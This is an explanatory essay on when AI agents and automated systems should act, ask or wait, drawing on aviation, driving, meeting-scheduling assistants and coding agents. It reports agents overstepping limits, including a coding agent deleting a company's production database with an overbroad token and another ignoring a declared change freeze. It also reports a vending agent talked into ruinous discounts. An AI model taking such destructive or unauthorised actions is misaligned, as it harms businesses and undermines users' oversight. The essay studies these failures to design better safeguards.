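For an automated system, asking is usually a quick way to wait and learn. An assistant that moves a file to the Trash instead of permanently deleting it can still act on what the user says in the next 30 days. If the designer has included asking and waiting among the options, the calculation already includes the value of being able to use later information. The OECD warns against treating this quasi-option value as a separate benefit, and adding a further penalty for irreversibility would count it twice.

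The effect may also be modest in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but made far less difference than ordinary questions such as how to value benefits to the rest of the world. Economists disagree about how generally the effect holds when a decision is a matter of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than many had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. The original result is better supported for all-or-nothing choices, such as deleting a file.

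### When an undo beats a question

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking a question loses 1, and undoing the action loses 3 in total, including the time it takes to find the mistake. The table compares several ways of handling the action.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act, with no undo | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
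| Ask somebody who always answers correctly | 0.8 × 10 − 1 | 7 |
| Act, with an undo for every error | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 | 7.4 |
| Act, with an undo, when the user notices half the errors | 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 | 4.7 |
| Ask somebody who misses half the errors, with no undo | 0.8 × 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 30 | 4 |

Acting without an undo is better than doing nothing, but asking first is much better still. With a reliable undo, acting becomes better than asking, because the user has to undo an action only when something goes wrong but would have to answer a question every time. If the user always answers correctly, though, acting is better only when the user notices at least 93% of the errors in time to undo them.

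If the person asked for approval misses half the errors, acting with an undo is better than asking, even when the user notices only half of the mistakes afterwards. Doing both may be better still. If the errors missed at approval are no harder to notice later than other errors, doing both is worth 5.35. If they are exactly the errors that the user also overlooks afterwards, the undo adds nothing and doing both is worth 4. This complete overlap is realistic when the same person approves the action and checks the result, since whatever misled them the first time may mislead them again.

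### A rule based on five criteria

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, turns considerations like these into a rule for AI systems that write, protect and test software. The rule uses five criteria:

- *Consequence* is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- *Reversibility* is whether, and how quickly, somebody can undo it.
- *Time-criticality* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
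- *Verifiability* is whether something independent of the acting model, such as an automatic test, can check the result.
- *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker could influence the information behind the action, or whether the action affects the system's own training data or safeguards.

Ghanem's criteria determine the highest level of autonomy an action may have, on a scale from L0, where a person does the work, to L4. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".

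| Highest level | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4: the system acts, and people hear afterwards or not at all | The undo is automatic and fast, the consequence is low, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| L3: the system acts within limits that a person set in advance | There is no time for review, and either a good undo or a good check exists; or the action meets all the L4 conditions but one | Blocking a network address for a fixed period |
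| L2: the system acts after approval | The consequence is high or the undo is poor, and there is time for review | Adding code that affects how users log in |
| L1: the system proposes | No good check exists, and either the consequence is high or attackers have influence | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| A person always decides | The action changes the system's goals, limits or safeguards | Retraining the model |

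The rule allows different levels of autonomy for the same kind of work, depending on the conditions. A system may attack an isolated copy of a company's software at L3, but needs approval for each live target. It may disconnect a live computer from the network at L3 if the company has built and tested automatic restoration, and otherwise only at L2. A system can therefore qualify for more autonomy if engineers build a way to undo its actions, even if the model is no more accurate.

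Ghanem leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low", so two companies could apply the rule to the same action and reach different levels. The conditions also overlap. For example, a minor action that has a good check and no exposure to attackers, but can't be undone, meets all except one of the L4 conditions and so qualifies for L3. If there is time to review it, it also qualifies for L2. The cautious reading is to take the lower level.

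The rule has no separate criterion for who bears the loss. It covers whether anybody will notice an error only indirectly, through verifiability and through the samples of past actions that people must check at L3. Ghanem argues from published studies and reports no test of whether organisations that follow the rule have fewer accidents.

### Building an undo instead of adding a question

Engineers have several ways to make an action reversible. A trash folder postpones permanent deletion. With a draft, the system does everything except the final step, as when LookOut filled in calendar entries for the user to save. Delayed sending holds a message briefly so the sender can cancel it. *Staging* keeps changes separate from the original until somebody accepts them, and a *snapshot* saves the state of a system so people can return to it.

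Drafts and staging still require a person to decide, but only once, at the end, when they can inspect the result. Trash folders and snapshots let the system finish without a person's decision, so they depend more on somebody noticing a mistake.

An undo also has to cover every route to the action, as an incident at PocketOS shows. This small company makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database while doing a routine task in a test environment. Wang and colleagues report that the agent used an access token that PocketOS had obtained for managing web domains, but that also allowed it to delete live data.

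The agent had sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Somebody making the same deletion in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel it. But the agent used the API, the interface for programs, where deletion took effect at once, even though a program can do the damage in seconds. Another customer lost data in the same way that April, and a Railway employee explained the difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*.

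Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, although Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that it had wiped them. The recovery was still incomplete because it couldn't restore the 30 hours of service that Computing says were lost. Much of that loss fell on the rental firms, and PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of them can't operate without the software.

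Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week later that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. A request for approval probably would not have protected PocketOS as well as that delay. The agent's command identified the storage volume by a string of letters and digits, and somebody who believed the agent was working on test data might have approved it.

Ghanem draws a similar lesson from a 2025 case in which an agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The instruction did not stop the agent, but a snapshot preserved the data.

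One drawback of delayed deletion is that it can look like a failure. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept repeating the delete command and reported a fault to Railway because the deleted volumes still appeared in a list. The deletion had worked, and the volumes were in their 48-hour waiting period. An agent could misread the list in the same way and look for a more forceful way to delete the volumes.

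A more serious weakness is that an agent may be able to delete what the user needs to undo its actions. Many programmers rely on Git, which records earlier versions of a project's files, but Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. They built YoloFS, a system that sits between the agent and the disk and holds every change until the user accepts it. The agent cannot accept changes itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed.

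Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, but they were still staged, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of times the user had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate.

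This is good evidence that an undo can replace many questions. It is weaker evidence about the remaining 3 tasks, because no real users reviewed the changes. In one, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and a hurried user might accept that as readily as the agent did. The test projects were also tiny, with at most 41 lines of code. YoloFS covers only files on the user's machine, so it couldn't have reversed PocketOS's request to Railway, although it might have made the agent ask before reading the file that held the token.

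### Cases where an undo is hard to define

A sent message is reversible only until somebody reads it. Wang and colleagues describe an Alexa speaker that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out when the employee told them. An apology or correction can limit the damage, but the recipient still knows what the message said. Delayed sending helps a person who spots a typing error at once, but does little for somebody who doesn't know the system is sending anything.

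Leaks are even harder to undo, because the harmful step may be one that changes nothing, such as reading a secret file, and a snapshot can't reverse that. YoloFS therefore asks before an agent opens files in sensitive places. Leaks made up 17% of the cases whose effects Zhong and colleagues analysed. A company can make a stolen password worthless by replacing it before anybody uses it, but there is no similar remedy for a leaked medical history.

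Many small reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible loss. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business persuaded the Claude agent that ran it to cut prices and give away stock, until the business went broke. The agent could have reversed any price cut the next morning, so a rule that applied to each cut separately would have allowed them all. A designer can instead limit the total, for example by requiring approval once the week's discounts reach a set amount.

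The time it takes to undo changes can also add up. If an assistant renames 400 files and each takes half a minute to change back, reversing all of them takes more than three hours. With a saved list of the old names, one command would restore them.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may commit money that nobody can recover, but delay may allow irreversible warming. Caution therefore doesn't automatically favour delay. Similarly, an assistant that waits for permission to book the last seat on a flight may lose the seat.

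In the numerical example, suppose the answer arrives in time with probability t, and the system does nothing if it doesn't. Asking is then worth 8t − 1. Acting with no undo is worth 2, so asking is better if t is above 37.5%. Acting with an undo is worth 4.7 when the user notices half the errors, so asking is better than that only if t is above about 71%.

### Sorting some common actions

The following defaults assume that the system is usually right and that a person can normally answer within a day. A hospital or a bank might reasonably be stricter.

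| Action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in a Downloads folder | Act | It changes nothing, and nobody outside sees the list |
| Move old thumbnails to the Trash | Act, then report | The user can restore everything for 30 days, and the report makes errors easier to notice |
| Draft a reply to a customer | Act | The customer sees nothing until the user sends it |
| Edit a staged copy of a program | Act, then ask before applying the changes | The original stays intact, and one review replaces many questions |
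| Block a suspicious network address for an hour | Act | The block ends by itself, while delay could help an attacker |
| Cut a shop's price by 5% | Act up to a weekly limit, then ask | The owner can reverse each cut but not the total loss |
| Send a contract to a client | Ask | Nobody can make the client forget the terms |
| Open a file of passwords | Ask | A snapshot can't reverse the reading of a secret |
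| Delete a customer database | Ask, and delay the deletion by 48 hours | Many people could suffer a severe loss, and the approver might miss the error |
| Diagnose odd readings in a power plant | Propose | A wrong diagnosis could do severe harm, and no independent test can confirm it |
| Remove another person from a waiting list | Defer to whoever runs the list | The loss falls on somebody for whom the user can't give permission |

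## Deciding who acts when there is no time to ask

Those defaults assume that somebody can answer within a day, but a driver heading for a stopped lorry has a few seconds. Asking helps only if the answer can arrive early enough to act on it before the harm occurs.

High stakes can therefore favour automatic action or count against it, depending on whether the greater harm would come from failing to act or from acting wrongly. By the earlier formula, a system that can't ask should act when the probability that the action is right exceeds L/(L + M), where L is the loss from a wrong action and M is the loss from failing to act. If a wrong permanent deletion would lose 500 minutes and failing to delete would lose 5, the threshold for deleting is 99%. If a needless emergency stop is one-fiftieth as bad as hitting the lorry, the threshold for braking is about 2%.

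According to Inagaki's *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (2005), pilots have 15 to 35 seconds when a cockpit system orders them to avoid another aircraft, and 20 to 30 seconds after an urgent warning that they are about to hit the ground. A collision warning in a car may leave only a few seconds, and the driver has had far less training.

### The rejected take-off

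Inagaki's main example is an engine alarm during take-off. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches its *decision speed*, V1, the pilots should stop. Once it has reached V1, they should take off anyway, because the aircraft might not be able to stop before the end of the runway.

Inagaki calculated the expected loss when a pilot decides whether to abort a takeoff after an alarm and when an automated system does. In the model, the alarm can be false, and the pilot can misjudge it or hesitate. Losses come from taking off when the aircraft should have stopped, stopping needlessly, and overrunning the runway. The better decision-maker depends on how close the aircraft is to V1 when the alarm sounds.

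| When the alarm sounds | Who can start braking before V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Both | The pilot |
| Just below V1 | The automation, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the numbers |
| Almost at V1 | Only the automation | Depends on the numbers |
| Too late for anyone to brake before V1 | Neither | The automation |

The pilot has the advantage at low speed, probably because there is time to consider whether the alarm is false. At the last moment, the aircraft has to take off whether or not the engine has failed, but a pilot might still brake. Inagaki had concluded in 2000 that designers should neither fully automate this decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

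A better display removes part of the case for automation. If the cockpit shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of only reporting an engine failure, the pilot and the automation have the same expected loss in the model's last phase. Inagaki and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator. The messages helped people decide correctly, but some who had full control still overran the runway, while nobody did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

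That computer could only force a take-off to continue, so it could not stop pilots from continuing one they should have rejected. Pilots sometimes make that mistake too, according to Air Pilots' *Rejected Take Offs* (2025), a safety briefing for airline crews.

### The case for letting a machine take over

Many designers follow the principle that a person must always have final authority over automation. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that safety sometimes requires an exception. Its example is a car whose computer detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and that the driver has not reacted. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes.

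To prevent a crash by braking, the computer must recognise the danger and recognise that the driver isn't braking. A warning works only if both of those happen and the driver also responds in time. With made-up numbers:

- braking prevents 0.95 × 0.99 = 94% of crashes
- warning prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70 = 66% of crashes

Automatic braking always prevents at least as many of these crashes as a warning does, because the warning adds another step that can fail. But the computer will also detect dangers that don't exist. A false warning is annoying, whereas needless braking could cause a car behind to run into this one. Suppose that in some period the computer meets 10 real emergencies with an inattentive driver and 20 false ones. Automatic braking prevents about 2.8 more crashes than warnings do, but it also causes 20 needless stops. It is the better choice if one crash does more harm than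 about 7 needless stops.

The computer could reduce false alarms by collecting more information before it decides. The delay suits automatic braking better than warnings, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to react.

One objection to letting the system act is that a person remains responsible for what it does. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Amy Pritchett raises the same problem for aircraft in a talk reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. Under US rules, a pilot can delegate authority to a machine but stays legally responsible for the flight. Pritchett warns that people must then supervise complex systems that act on their own, and are expected to notice subtle problems and take over instantly.

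Inagaki and Sheridan reply that formal authority is worth little to someone who has no time to use it. If a driver had half a second to react, it makes little sense to blame them for the crash just because the design left every decision to them. This is a good answer to the claim that people should always keep control, but it doesn't settle who should answer for a crash that the machine causes by braking for no reason. It is hard to hold the driver responsible for that crash, since they had no say in the braking.

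### Three systems and who can override whom

Aircraft and cars already use several answers to the question of authority.

| System | What the machine does | Who can override whom |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance in airliners | Orders the crew to climb or descend | Its order outranks the air-traffic controller's, but the pilots fly the aircraft and can disobey |
| Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft | Warns the pilot, then pulls up if there is no response | The pilot can keep the computer out by pulling up first; otherwise the computer overrides the pilot |
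| Automatic emergency braking in cars | Brakes with a warning, or shortly after one | The driver can brake first; whether the driver can cancel the braking depends on the design |

The airliner system, TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that, at high altitude, TCAS alerts both crews when the closest approach is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds, it orders one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. Pilots should respond within five seconds, without asking the controller.

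On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two radar screens about three metres apart, and maintenance had put the main telephone system out of service. The last minute went as follows:

- 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend.
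- At 36 seconds, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS.
- At 29 seconds, the controller told the Tupolev again to descend.
- At 13 seconds, the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS order, but the controller was busy at the other screen.

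All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Each crew had followed its own training. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard, while the Boeing's operator told its pilots to obey TCAS. The German investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) lists the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's continued descent as immediate causes, and incomplete and partly contradictory international rules as an underlying one.

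TCAS had chosen manoeuvres that would have separated the aircraft, but only if both crews obeyed. In a near-collision between two Japanese airliners 17 months earlier, one crew had also obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS. A sudden manoeuvre to avoid that collision seriously injured nine people.

Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now clearly requires pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports on a study of nine million flight hours in Europe. Crews followed only 38% of the orders, and they either failed to follow or flew opposite to 58%. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the order, but crews still failed to fly almost a third of the orders correctly.

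These figures show that giving a machine's order the highest rank doesn't ensure that people carry it out. They don't show how many collisions nearly happened. Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation behind the study, says it is "not well placed" to determine directly whether safety suffers, according to FlightGlobal. Airbus offers a function, linked to the autopilot and the pilots' guidance display, that helps crews follow TCAS orders accurately.

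Airliners have a system that warns the crew about terrain and leaves the flying to them. Inagaki describes a ground-collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft that also warns the pilot first, but takes control and performs the escape manoeuvre if the pilot doesn't respond. A pilot who doesn't respond while diving at the ground may be unconscious or disoriented, so the lack of response is a reason for the system to act. Inagaki doesn't say how many aircraft the system has saved or how often it has intervened needlessly.

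Inagaki and Furukawa simulated drivers who were using automatic speed and steering control when the car ahead braked hard. They compared a warning alone, a warning followed by automatic braking if the driver didn't respond, and automatic braking at the same moment as the warning. The warning alone led to significantly more accidents than either kind of automatic braking. After a long uneventful drive, the simulated drivers paid less attention and needed time to understand what was happening.

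People don't welcome every kind of takeover. Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which people readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a car that ignored their steering when they tried to move into the path of a faster vehicle. Ignoring the steering prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does something they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

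One compromise is to make the steering wheel stiffer, so that a driver who is sure can still turn it. This prevents fewer accidents than ignoring the driver's steering but does less harm when the computer is wrong. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so real drivers may be less accepting of automatic braking too.

### Asking, waiting and buying time

Many decisions can wait minutes or hours, but the person may not reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied this problem with software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an assistant called Friday. If the user seemed likely to be late, Friday had to decide whether to delay the meeting, cancel it or tell the others that the user was coming.

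The first version learned from users' past choices when to decide by itself and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday made the decision itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes. This led to new failures:

- One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired.
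- Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a time limit expired.
- The assistant that volunteered its user also wrongly cancelled his meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from earlier examples.
- One delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The time limit ended the waiting but forced Friday to make decisions it was bad at. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are planned sequences of steps. The system can ask one person, wait for a set time, ask somebody else, act to allow more time for an answer, and finally decide for itself. They write "ask the human, wait five minutes, then let the agent decide" as H(5)A. D stands for a step that allows more time, such as delaying the meeting by 15 minutes, so HDHA means ask, delay, ask again, then decide.

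To compare strategies, they estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely each is to reply by a given time, how fast the harm from waiting grows, and how much is lost by arranging for more time. They assume that a user at a desk takes five minutes to reply on average, and a user with a handheld device an hour. The table gives the values they calculated for some situations. Higher values are better.

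| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | About −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | About −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge negative values come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so they show only that Friday should never wait indefinitely. Asking first is clearly worthwhile for the small meetings. For the large meeting, a user who is away will probably reply too late, so asking is no better than deciding alone.

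The system should take a decision back from the user when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the expected benefit of getting the user's answer. Suppose having the user's answer instead of Friday's own guess is worth 30 minutes of people's time, and there is a 20% chance that the answer will arrive in the next minute. Waiting another minute is then worth about 6 minutes of people's time. Friday should keep waiting if three people are already in the meeting room, because they lose only 3 minutes in total, but it should decide if eight are there.

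Buying time helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who is asleep won't use it. Each delay is more annoying than the last, so the new version of Friday counted them and could not delay a meeting more than three times. It chose one long delay over many short ones.

The new version monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months in 2000. It delayed many of them without asking and never repeated the serious errors. Users could also set firm limits, such as forbidding Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. The evidence is encouraging but comes from about ten users in one research group, which included the system's designers. The method also assumes that any answer the user gives is correct.

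### When every car asks at once

In Friday's calculations, the chance of a reply depends only on the user, but when many systems share the same few people, it also depends on how many other systems are asking them.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's driverless taxis responded. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, the power cut also caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion.

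Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. In the congestion, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach the company.

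Waymo hasn't said how many requests its staff received, but an example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose ten people each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20. If 15 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 40 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every minute and reaches 1,200 after an hour. A car that sends a request then will wait an hour for an answer. Tests on ordinary days would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because dark traffic lights are rare and usually affect few cars at a time.

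The requests had a common cause, so many were probably about the same fact. Once somebody knew that the power was out across a district, one message could have answered requests from many cars. Waymo is taking a similar approach by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

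This remedy removes some questions but doesn't help with every jam. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. People who deal with each car separately could miss that.

### Silence, veto windows and holding states

Every system that asks needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers, and the wording of the question can hide that rule. Inagaki imagines a car with automatic steering whose computer detects that the driver has stopped paying attention and tries to hand back the steering. If it asks "Shall I let you drive yourself?" and the driver says nothing, the automation keeps steering. If it announces that it will hand over control in a few seconds and the driver says nothing, a possibly drowsy driver has to steer.

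A sensible default depends on what silence is likely to mean and which mistake is worse. An assistant that gets no reply about deleting files should keep them, because the user is probably just busy and the files can wait. The fighter aircraft should pull up if the pilot doesn't respond. Friday can delay a meeting after five minutes without a reply, but it shouldn't cancel one for that reason alone.

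A veto only works if people have enough time to notice the announcement, understand it and respond. The system's action must also take effect before the harm occurs. Suppose a patient whose breathing is failing will suffer serious harm in four minutes, and cutting the dose from the hospital's painkiller pump takes two minutes to work. The veto window can then be at most two minutes. If doctors answer 15% of night alarms within 30 seconds and 60% within two minutes, a pump with a 30-second window will act without a doctor's response in 85% of cases. Requiring approval instead would leave 40% of patients without a dose cut in time.

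Because a doctor can easily reverse a dose reduction, the pump has a better option than either. It can reduce the dose at once, tell the doctor, and ask whether to restore it. This gains time, as delaying a meeting did for Friday. The hospital should still limit how often the pump may do this without an answer from the doctor, since repeated false alarms could leave a patient in pain all night.

A system that waits also needs a *safe holding state*, in which it can stay without doing harm until somebody replies. Files can wait in a staging folder, but an aircraft at take-off speed has no safe holding state, so somebody must decide before the flight who will act. Stopping may be safe for a driverless car on a quiet street but not at a junction that an ambulance needs to cross. The car should therefore be able to pull over without asking anyone, and the company has to check that there is room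 for the whole fleet to do so at once.

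## Whether the person asked can catch the error

A timely answer is useful only if the person giving it notices when something is wrong. In studies of pilots, doctors and people working with AI agents, the miss rate (the share of wrong actions that people approve) is often high.

### Why people approve mistakes

*Complacency* means not checking a machine because it is usually right. It arises because people have limited attention and, when they have other work, give little of it to a machine that rarely fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and monitor an automated system that dealt with engine faults. Participants whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system's reliability kept changing. But when people had nothing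 to do except monitor, they caught nearly all the failures, so they could see them if they looked.

*Automation bias*, a term from Mosier and Skitka's work in the 1990s, occurs when people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. They then miss problems that the machine doesn't report and follow advice that the evidence contradicts. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both errors by giving students a simulated flight task. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Students whose aid failed to report the same events responded correctly to 59%, although their gauges showed what was happening. They also often followed the aid's advice when the gauges showed that it was wrong.

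Complacency and automation bias can look alike to an observer. A complacent user approves the deletion of 40 files without opening the list, while a user with automation bias opens the list, sees signed_lease.pdf, and approves anyway, assuming the assistant had a good reason to include it.

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's attention to requests as they pile up. Nearly every request should be approved, so reading them takes effort that rarely changes the answer, and approving becomes a habit. Asking less often should reduce fatigue, but it won't eliminate automation bias, which can affect even the first request.

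Experts can also miss a system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

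### Pilots who consented to flawed plans

In a survey, airline pilots said they preferred management by consent because it kept them in control. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how much control it gives. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air-traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction had incompatible goals, and in others, the aircraft's automated systems carried out a sound instruction incorrectly.

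The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often missed conflicts and let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out wrongly, and they missed these conflicts most often when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains why it is hard to catch actions a system takes beyond what it was asked to do. Pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments in a regular pattern, but check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. On some aircraft, for example, choosing a different runway makes the flight computer delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent, and a pilot who doesn't expect this has no reason to check for it.

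A person can look in the right place and still miss the error. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed didn't notice the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Scepticism doesn't necessarily help users catch errors. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots' low trust in the automation contributed to poor detection, as did their high trust in air-traffic control. Warning users that an assistant makes mistakes may therefore do little good if they can't tell what it is about to do.

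AI agents also do more than people expect. An assistant might clear the thumbnails and then empty a backup folder to save more space. It has completed its task, and a user who only checks that the thumbnails are on the list will approve both steps.

### What an approval rate can and can't show

Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

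The person asked may well catch the error, but an approval rate can't show whether they do. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer refuses all 20, plus 10 harmless ones out of caution. A careless reviewer refuses 30 at random, and on average fewer than one of these is wrong. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful reviewer misses none of the wrong ones, while the careless reviewer misses 97% of them on average.

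Most of an agent's actions probably deserve approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models appeared to be irreversible. However, a language model made these classifications, and a reversible action can still be wrong.

Anthropic also points out that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This shows that users don't approve everything. The gap is weaker evidence that they are careless with prompts, because they have many reasons to want a plan changed and far fewer to refuse a command that runs some tests.

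The miss rate can only be measured with requests that are known to be wrong. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers refused, so the miss rate was 86%.

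The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they missed about 83% of them even early in a session.

The testers had no files of their own at risk, and developers working on their own projects may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that has a program review most actions in the user's place. But the effect is so large that the true miss rate could be much lower and still worry a designer. At a miss rate of 86%, a half-minute question about the Downloads folder is barely worth asking under the earlier formula, even before a permanent deletion.

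People are better at catching errors when they understand the request and there are more errors to find. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action approved these seven 40% of the time.

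Even that figure depends on what counts as an error. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome and 88% of these participants approved. If that action is excluded, the approval rate falls to 32%.

Another group in Yan's study first set rules for when the agent had to ask. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, but they felt no less in control than the other participants. A user's sense of control is therefore a poor measure of how often they miss such actions.

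### From approving each step to watching the work

Many users of coding agents eventually stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Yet more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

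According to Anthropic, users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, users can oversee an agent without approving every step, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The figures also fit less reassuring explanations:

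- *Users may be tired of prompts.* Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so a user who wanted fewer interruptions had to change the settings. By Anthropic's later count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.
- *The experienced users may be different people.* The study covered users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the beginning.
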